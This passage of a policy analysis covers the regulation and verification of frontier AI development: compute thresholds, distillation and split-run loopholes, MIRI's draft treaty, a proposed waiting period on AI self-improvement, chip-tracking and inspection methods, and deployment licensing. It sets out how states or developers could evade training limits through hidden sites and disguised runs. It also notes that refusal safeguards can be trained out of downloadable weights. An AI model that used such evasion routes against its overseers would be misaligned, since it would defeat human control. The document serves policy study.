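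This gap matters most when the model is doing AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Under these conditions, better software alone could make progress accelerate if AI took over research tasks quickly enough and did enough extra work with each unit of computation. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and research effort by 0.86. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is therefore 1.07, and any ratio above 1 is enough to sustain the acceleration.

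Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of runaway progress. The model also leaves out the computation researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress. Still, the result suggests that freezing the world's stock of chips might not stop rapid progress. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict companies less than a freeze, because they could still use their remaining chips for research.

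Another way to avoid a threshold is distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs. Suppose a company uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. This model then generates 500 billion of the 5 trillion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The small model's own training run takes only 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the computation in the final run may be a poor guide to what such a model can do.

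Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic data. In the example, this adds 4 × 10²³ operations and brings the small model's total to 6.4 × 10²³, about a sixteenth of the threshold. If the developer had bought the synthetic data from another company, it might not know the size of the model that generated the data, and then it could not calculate the total.

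Developers can also dispute what counts as one run. A company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, release it, and later train it with another 8 × 10²⁴. Each stage is below the EU's threshold, but together they exceed it. The EU and California therefore add later training to the original total. MIRI's limit on further training of older models applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. Inspectors would at least see a series of runs above 10²² operations, because they have to approve each one.

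### Who may change the number

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these objections, but reply that a threshold is only a first filter. It spares most developers from dealing with the regulator and identifies a small group of models that deserve closer examination. The EU's law works this way, because the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers duties, but a weaker defence of one that prohibits training, since a model that nobody may train never reaches the closer examination.

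Supporters add that governments can revise the threshold, but to offset a sixfold yearly gain, a regulator would need to lower it by about 14% every month. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects. In California, a state department can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it.

MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. If either government benefited from better algorithms, it could therefore restore the old threshold by using its veto. Removing the veto would solve that problem, but neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets foreign officials tighten its limits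 indefinitely.

Many countries avoid the problem because their rules set no numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules of 20 jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. They chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excluded the United States and China. Seventeen had at least one definition of general-purpose AI, and 15 of these relied on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea added a quantitative trigger, and both also gave an authority the power to designate models.

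Schwab and colleagues counted France and Germany separately and assessed their definitions on domestic rules alone, although the EU's threshold applies in both countries. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, the finding shows that there is little legal practice to copy. A written description does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it gives a company more room to argue that its model doesn't fit than a numerical threshold does, and a company can check whether it will exceed a numerical threshold before it starts training.

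### Other kinds of trigger

Each alternative to a compute threshold requires an enforcer to observe something different.

| Rule | What an enforcer would have to observe | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The chips in use, the running time and the purpose of the work | Distillation, or division of one run into several |
| Capability trigger | What the model can do under thorough testing | Tests that fail to bring out its full abilities |
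| Developer-based trigger | Revenue, spending and links between companies | A small or newly separate company |
| Research restrictions | What researchers work on and which methods they use | A small secret team |
| Waiting period | When training ended and what staff do with the new model | Use of an unfinished version |

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It matches the risk better than a trigger based on computation does, and it works equally well for distilled models. But the tests come during or after training, when the company already has the model and a thief may be able to steal it. People can also dispute the results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that contested judgements about which models to block are unavoidable, given the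 current state of risk assessment. Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress.

Rules can apply to large developers instead of models. California partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A regulator can check revenue in company accounts, and the figure doesn't depend on how the company divides its training runs or how much computation its models use to answer questions. California also counts affiliated companies together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by setting up a subsidiary. But a revenue threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap training method, and it is meaningless for a government laboratory.

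Lifland favours another company-wide measure, a cap on the computation that companies devote to AI research and development. Unlike a limit on single training runs, it would cover experiments and AI systems that do research. To enforce it, an inspector would have to find out how a company divides its chips between research and serving customers. The same chips can do both, so records of electricity use would not be enough.

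MIRI would respond to better algorithms by restricting the research that produces them. Its draft covers research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would class each topic as controlled (open to its review) or banned. States could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

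Scher and colleagues say they dislike banning research but see no substitute. They worry about sudden gains as well as the steady yearly ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. To verify the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

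The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides a legal precedent by treating information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private. Courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Knowledge about AI would be harder to keep secret because it is already widespread, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some alternative approaches. The small number of experts is also less reassuring if AI systems can take over part of their work.

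### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, without stopping it, so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law with five elements. They include outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, but the new idea is a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

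Lifland quotes the essay's proposed limit, a waiting period that would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and that an agency could extend substantially. During this period, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

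Anthropic has voluntarily promised a 14-day delay as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could lengthen.

Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days.

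The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, which these waits would not provide. The two analyses use the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A much longer wait might achieve more, and the proposal would let an agency impose one.

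An advantage of a waiting period is that enforcers don't have to infer a model's danger from the amount of computation used to train it. But someone must decide whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Inspectors would also need records of how employees used the model inside the company. Those records might not show whether it had helped with safety or capabilities research, because both can involve the same code. Anthropic's promised waiting period begins after training, which leaves open whether staff may use an unfinished version before then.

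### Whether to halt

Some critics think any such delay would be inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of a canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a catastrophic model. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more risk than governments accept from the nuclear industry.

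Scher and colleagues also want a long halt, possibly lasting decades. Their main reason is alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think developers are not on course to solve it before building superintelligence. One reply is that AI could soon do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned.

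Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and patients would wait longer for treatments that AI could help find. Amodei also believes that developers can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would have drawbacks. It would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead and exposing some secrets to inspectors, and a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers.

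The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a halt by the United States alone, and MIRI largely agrees with it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. The treaty they propose would stop both countries, so the objection to it has to be that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Amodei's plan also assumes that the United States has some time to spare. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China.

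The time needed for safety work depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development now and negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Both are extrapolating from weaker models, because there is no example yet of developers aligning a superintelligent system or failing to.

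Delay also changes what a halt would have to cover. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so it was reasonable to restrict training and leave most use alone. By October 2026, Tadepalli could cite AI companies' reports that their models were speeding up internal research. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control how companies run them as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring.

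## Checking that training limits are kept

To check a limit on training, inspectors have to find the AI chips, learn what the chips are doing, and make sure that no chips or workloads are missing from the declarations. They have to do all three, because a complete record of one data centre proves little if the same government runs a second that inspectors don't know about.

Three studies examine the whole problem. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025, catalogues dozens of methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and sorted more than 20 methods into six layers, three technical and three that rely on people. For *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap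 and Barten compared eight earlier proposals and asked how small a site could be before each kind of check stopped working.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Major powers strongly want an agreement, but a state may spend billions on cheating | A determined state tries to hide violations | Enforcers carry out the proposed controls successfully |
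| Scale | Any run above an agreed limit, which may mean monitoring small sites | Thousands of high-end chips in use for several months | Any threshold, but only specialised AI chips |
| Main finding | Checks are probably feasible with enough access, but most methods need years of development | Six largely independent layers could work, but the technical ones need more research | The search for hidden sites fails first, below about 10,000 chips |
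| Left out | Penalties, and most risks from models after training | Small-scale use, the choice of inspecting body, penalties | Law and politics, consumer chips, how rivals check each other, penalties |

### Finding the chips

The studies measure computing power in H100-equivalents. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip twice as fast counts as two.

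New chips are fairly easy to track. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Three companies make the memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and sale to a monitored data centre.

No such record exists for most chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and identified buildings that hold 15% of the total, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million chips unexplained, enough for 100 hidden sites with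 10,000 chips each.

Governments can find out more than public researchers can. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, though these would not show where smuggled chips ended up. Officials could also question the technicians who install cooling equipment, or buy chips from owners who would rather sell them than move them to a monitored site.

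Satellites can find large sites without anyone's cooperation. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, all the equipment fits into a 12-metre container.

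Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A 10-megawatt cluster is unusual in drawing steady power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the United States has at least 137 of them. A cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized shop or office, and there are millions of those.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, with searches for secret buildings as a useful supplement. They expect that a state with the chips could hide a 5,000-chip site, and that several such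 sites could share one training run.

A chip could also report its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this location check would take two to four years to develop. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip, might take one to two years, plus another year to manufacture and install.

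Estimates of when secure on-chip controls will be ready tend to slip. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites an early 2024 estimate that they were two to five years away. More than a year later, the annotators knew of no significant progress and thought the controls would take another two to five years.

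### The 16-chip cap

MIRI's draft would require states to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many, so the rule would spare hobbyists. The annotators say they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, though they think the threshold might have to fall to eight.

The cap works by making a forbidden run very slow. The time a run takes is

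time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 running at about 40% of its 16-bit maximum performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, they reach 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, in about 18 days, and 10²⁴, the level the treaty prohibits, in about five years.

MIRI's own figures are 7.3 days and two years. MIRI assumes that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at half their maximum speed. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as one full operation, so inspectors would be wise to plan for the shorter times.

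| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁴ on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |

Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could do a training run that should have been monitored, and MIRI accepts this. A prohibited run on those chips would take so long that the result would probably be out of date.

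Larger sites need much closer attention. If inspectors came every 90 days, a site with more than about 320 chips could complete a prohibited run between visits. On MIRI's assumptions, the threshold is about 130 chips. With monthly visits, the thresholds rise to about 960 and 390. A site with 10,000 chips could finish a run in about three days. Inspectors might discover the run later from records, but by then the model would exist and somebody could have copied it.

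For this reason, MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring, with cameras, sensors and inspectors on site. Other industries already accept similar monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

The annotated draft lets a state request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site when it suspects another state of cheating. A majority of a 15-member council must approve each inspection, and the suspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. If the accusing state asks for an explanation first, it may wait five days for the answer, which is longer than a 10,000-chip site needs to complete the run. The later version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus between the United States and China, which appears to let either country block an inspection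 of its own sites.

The arithmetic also seems to explain MIRI's timetable for registering existing clusters. Officials must have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of exactly 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach 10²⁴ and a cluster of exactly 100 needs 117 days, so officials would register both just in time. But a cluster of 9,000 chips, which also doesn't have to be monitored until day 10, could reach 10²⁴ in about 31 hours.

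Small sites become a bigger problem if they work together. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if the slow connections between them didn't reduce their speed, though in practice they would lose some. MIRI's definition treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, however far apart they are, so this would be illegal, but no single building would look unusual from above or use much power. MIRI also proposes banning research into distributed training, partly so that slow connections continue to slow training down a lot.

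### Learning what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to tell training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. Both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could read the code that the chips run, which requires no new technology but exposes the developer's secrets. They could also have the site switched off and check that it stays off.

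The studies disagree about how hard this step is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors can control known sites, largely because a government can cut the power if any doubt remains. Scher and Thiergart call the problem difficult because they want permitted work to continue. Both judgements are reasonable, but the problem of checking limits while work continues matters more, because AI now does a great deal of economically useful work and few governments would join a treaty that regularly turned off their data centres.

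Inspectors can learn less from measurements taken outside the chips than from the code. Training and ordinary use often differ in power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips are, but an operator could disguise training by running it somewhat more slowly, a delay that a government could tolerate. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once while instruments record the site's normal pattern. Inspectors would then monitor only the instruments, and reread the code if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than two years to develop. But developers change their software often, so inspectors might have to reread the code frequently.

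A more robust method is for the operator to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. One group can answer questions on its own, and its answers are only text, but in a large training run the groups have to keep exchanging adjustments to the whole model.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending it over a link of one gigabit a second takes nearly 19 minutes. A training run that needed a million such exchanges would take more than 35 years. The same link could carry millions of words of text a second.

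Scher and Thiergart think states could introduce these limits in less than a year, with existing equipment and no access to code. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them. But the limits could also obstruct legitimate services that produce images or video, and they would become less effective if developers found ways to train with fewer exchanges.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model generating attempts at problems looks just like one answering customers' questions. Groups of chips with slow connections could generate these attempts and send the text to a smaller group that adjusts the model. Limits on connections between chips are therefore better at stopping the first stage of training than the later ones.

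Partial re-running checks whether a declared run took place. The operator records the code, data and random numbers, and saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results. If the operator has falsified 5% of the intervals and inspectors choose 60 at random, the chance of including at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Inspectors can therefore check a very large run with a much smaller computer.

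Both sides have to trust that computer, and building it is one reason Scher and Thiergart's estimate runs from one to five years. Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same computation may give slightly different results, because chips don't always perform their arithmetic in the same order. Inspectors have to allow for these differences to avoid accusing honest operators, but if they allow too much, they may accept a false record.

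Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could automate much of this work. The first uses the chips' security features, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a log of the chip's work. The second layer uses network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. The third combines re-running with power meters and other sensors. Engineers could fit taps and sensors to existing chips, but the first layer might require replacing insecure chips.

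| Method | What it could establish | Development time estimated by Scher and Thiergart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and chip counts | Which chips are at declared sites | Under 1 year | Misses undeclared sites |
| Slow links between groups | Chips cannot efficiently join a large run | Under 1 year | Better distributed training |
| Power and network patterns | The site still does approved work | Under 2 years | Software changes |
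| Location reports | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years | Extracted keys |
| Partial re-running | A declared run took place | 1–5 years | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Secure processor attached to the chip | What the chip is doing, with the power to block it | 2–5 years | Hidden flaws in the device |

The estimates date from late 2024 and assume the work is funded. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for controlling known chips as proposed but unfinished.

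### Testing whether the account is complete

Re-running can show that a declared run is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors compare the work they have confirmed with the work the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 3.2% of that, so inspectors would have to account for almost 97% of the site's capacity to rule out a prohibited run. At a site ten times as large, they would have to account for 99.7%.

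Ordinary inefficiency can be larger than these margins. Chips often calculate a result twice to avoid storing it in memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator has done nothing wrong, yet the unexplained part is five times the size of a run that MIRI's treaty would prohibit. Limits on links avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors can show, without accounting for every operation, that a group of chips could not have joined a larger run.

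Baker and colleagues designed their framework for larger violations, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's limit. A system that met the framework's standard could therefore miss a run that MIRI considers unacceptable. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features and network taps might also cover smaller uses, but they expect sensors and people to be less reliable for those.

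They also point out that a cheating state will choose whichever route inspectors watch least closely. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing a secret training run at a declared site, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible state would build a hidden site. Inspectors would then have about a 30% chance of catching it, and better sensors at declared sites would not raise that chance.

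People can provide evidence of hidden sites that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. All three exist in other fields and need little new technology. The annotated draft from If Anyone Builds It would let whistleblowers report anonymously, forbid retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families.

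How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but one with ten people has only an 18% chance. Whistleblowers, like satellites, are therefore least likely to reveal small sites. The true chances of exposure might be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten their relatives.

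False alarms become a serious problem when inspectors search for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres use at least as much power as a 1,000-chip cluster. Suppose one country has 10,000 buildings that might hold such a cluster and only one does. A test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings would produce about 500 false alarms. The annotated draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need about 25 years to visit all the flagged buildings.

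Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence to shorten the list, for example by matching power records with chip sales. If the evidence remained unclear, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first request an explanation, then investigate further, and only later demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause. This protects innocent operators but delays action against guilty ones.

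### Trade secrets and the spread of technology

Inspectors most need the records that a rival would most like to steal. A thief with a copy of the weights can use a model without paying to train it, and a competitor with the training code can improve its own next model. MIRI's draft would require developers to hand over all the code for a monitored run before it starts and to give inspectors supervised access to the data.

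Inspectors who read another country's code will remember any good ideas in it. If their government learned of those ideas, a treaty meant to slow AI development could speed it up in the country that was behind. This risk is smaller under MIRI's treaty, because monitored runs may use only methods on an approved list. It would be greater under a treaty that set a high training limit and left companies free to invent new methods.

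Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to test an operator's weights, data and code without seeing them. The operator would put these into a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The inspectors' tests would run inside it, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. A thousand such results contain at most a thousand bits of information, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter contains about 1.1 trillion, so nobody could steal the model this way. But a valuable training method may take up only a few lines of code, so the two sides would also have to agree on which questions the inspectors could ask.

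A version of this already exists in confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips that lets several parties combine encrypted data for a program they have all approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, to run confidential safety tests. Those partners wanted the test to succeed, whereas a hostile government with physical possession of the chips would be much harder to guard against. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of confidential computing.

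The monitoring equipment can also cause distrust. China might suspect that an American sensor was sending out more than power readings, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese one was reporting false ones. Scher and Thiergart think the two sides could need years of joint work before they trusted a shared data centre. Simple devices that both sides can take apart would be easier to agree on than advanced chips.

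Arms control offers a less intrusive model. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not go inside. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips entering and leaving without learning anything about the code, but they could not tell from this whether the chips were training a model.

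Even a list of the sites where chips are kept is sensitive, because it shows other states where to attack. Iran agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges at two declared sites, and Israel and the United States attacked both in June 2025. The annotators consider this vulnerability an advantage of bringing chips together, since other states could strike the sites in a crisis. A government that expected to be attacked would see it as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

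### What existing tools could show

If the United States and China agreed to a limit tomorrow, within months they could register their largest data centres, count the chips in them and station inspectors there. They could confirm that some clusters were off and install slower links in others. With satellites and sales records, they could probably find any site with tens of thousands of chips that nobody had tried to hide. Neither government can formally demand nearly this much of the other today.

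Inspectors could not rule out that a rival had a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, or that someone was exceeding the 16-chip cap. They also could not be sure that a large site serving customers wasn't secretly training models, unless they read its code or accepted strict limits on its network links as sufficient proof.

How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. Suppose a state hides a site with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellite detection begins to fail. The site could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days and one of 10²⁵ in about 29. A run of 10²⁶ would take more than nine months, and one of 10²⁷ nearly eight years. Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set a prohibition: MIRI's at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

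Existing tools could therefore give reasonable assurance that developers are keeping to a limit of 10²⁷, but very little that they are keeping to MIRI's. The higher limit would also allow models at least as large as today's, and MIRI thinks that is already too dangerous. A government that wants strict limits has to accept either much more intrusive inspections or a substantial chance that someone will cheat.

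Even the higher limit would become harder to check as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computation chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Satellites detect a site by its heat and cooling equipment, so the largest site that could escape them could do about 2.6 times as much computation after two years. The eight-year run would then take about three years, even without better algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to give societies time to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

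## Permission to deploy

A rule on deployment applies after training, when evaluators can test the finished model instead of guessing at its abilities from the chips and electricity used to train it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 white paper that introduced the term "frontier model", made an early case for such rules. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and once a model is in use, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse or keep the capabilities from spreading. The paper therefore called for safety standards on deployment as well as development, and a way to make companies comply.

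Some American legislators would make a company wait for the government's approval before deploying a model, while others would only make it test the model or give outsiders access.

### How a licence works

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and wants to start selling it in April under a licensing law. It sends the licensing authority its own test results, a description of its safeguards and a plan for who will use the model. Evaluators also need everything required to run the model themselves. Under one Senate bill, that means the weights, configuration files, runtimes and software libraries, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

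The evaluators first test the model without its safeguards, to find the worst it could do. They might train it further on a dangerous task or connect it to laboratory software, because a determined user could do the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' published policies already include an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities.

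Next the evaluators restore the safeguards and try to bypass them. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen, but almost always refuses to, may be acceptable as an online service. It is much less acceptable as a download, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

The authority then approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. It might allow the online service but forbid downloads of the model, or limit the biology features to laboratories it has vetted. In the Millennium Project's scheme, a national authority makes this decision.

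The authority must be able to revise its approval, because the company will change the model and people will learn more about it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, gives examples of changes that could call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. If the authority withdraws its approval, the company has to switch the service off.

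The United States has already tried something close to withdrawal. For 18 days in June 2026, government action made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

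So a government can remove a hosted model from users everywhere within a short time. But the episode is a poor example of licensing, because the administration had published no standard for companies to meet. In August five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque criteria (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The framework was still secret by mid-October, and Conner could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A company can't prepare evidence that it meets a standard it doesn't know, and a court would struggle to say whether a refusal was arbitrary.

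### Licences and weaker duties

The legal effect of testing a model before release varies a great deal, even if the tests show that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. People often call any such test a licence.

- **Duty to assess.** The company must run the tests and record the result. Unless another rule forbids it, the company may still release the model.
- **Duty to give access.** Outside evaluators learn of the danger too, but they can only advise the company.
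- **Power to block.** The company may release the model unless the government orders it not to.
- **Licence.** The company may not release the model until the government approves it.

Requiring a licence and having a power to block produce the same outcome if the authority works quickly and well, but not if it is slow. With a backlog of 20 models, a licensing authority delays 20 releases, most of them probably harmless. An authority that can only block lets all 20 go ahead, including any dangerous ones. Licensing therefore makes more sense the more harm a single mistake could do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

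The European Union relies mainly on a duty to assess. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that these duties don't depend only on how somebody uses the model.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before release, and bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later require them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

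### What the Millennium Project's panel wanted

Among the Millennium Project's respondents, 57% gave a 9 or 10 to making developers prove safety before they get a licence, but only 39% did so for national licensing procedures, which the Millennium Project described as a "trust label". Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties, to check that a developer still met its licence terms, got a 9 or 10 from 47%.

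Continuous real-time auditing through software embedded in every AGI got 29%. A related item on continuous audit systems, which didn't mention embedded software, got 44%, so the software may have put people off. One respondent pointed out that such software would do little about anyone who ignored the law. Another asked who would carry out continuous audits and which organisation was truly impartial.

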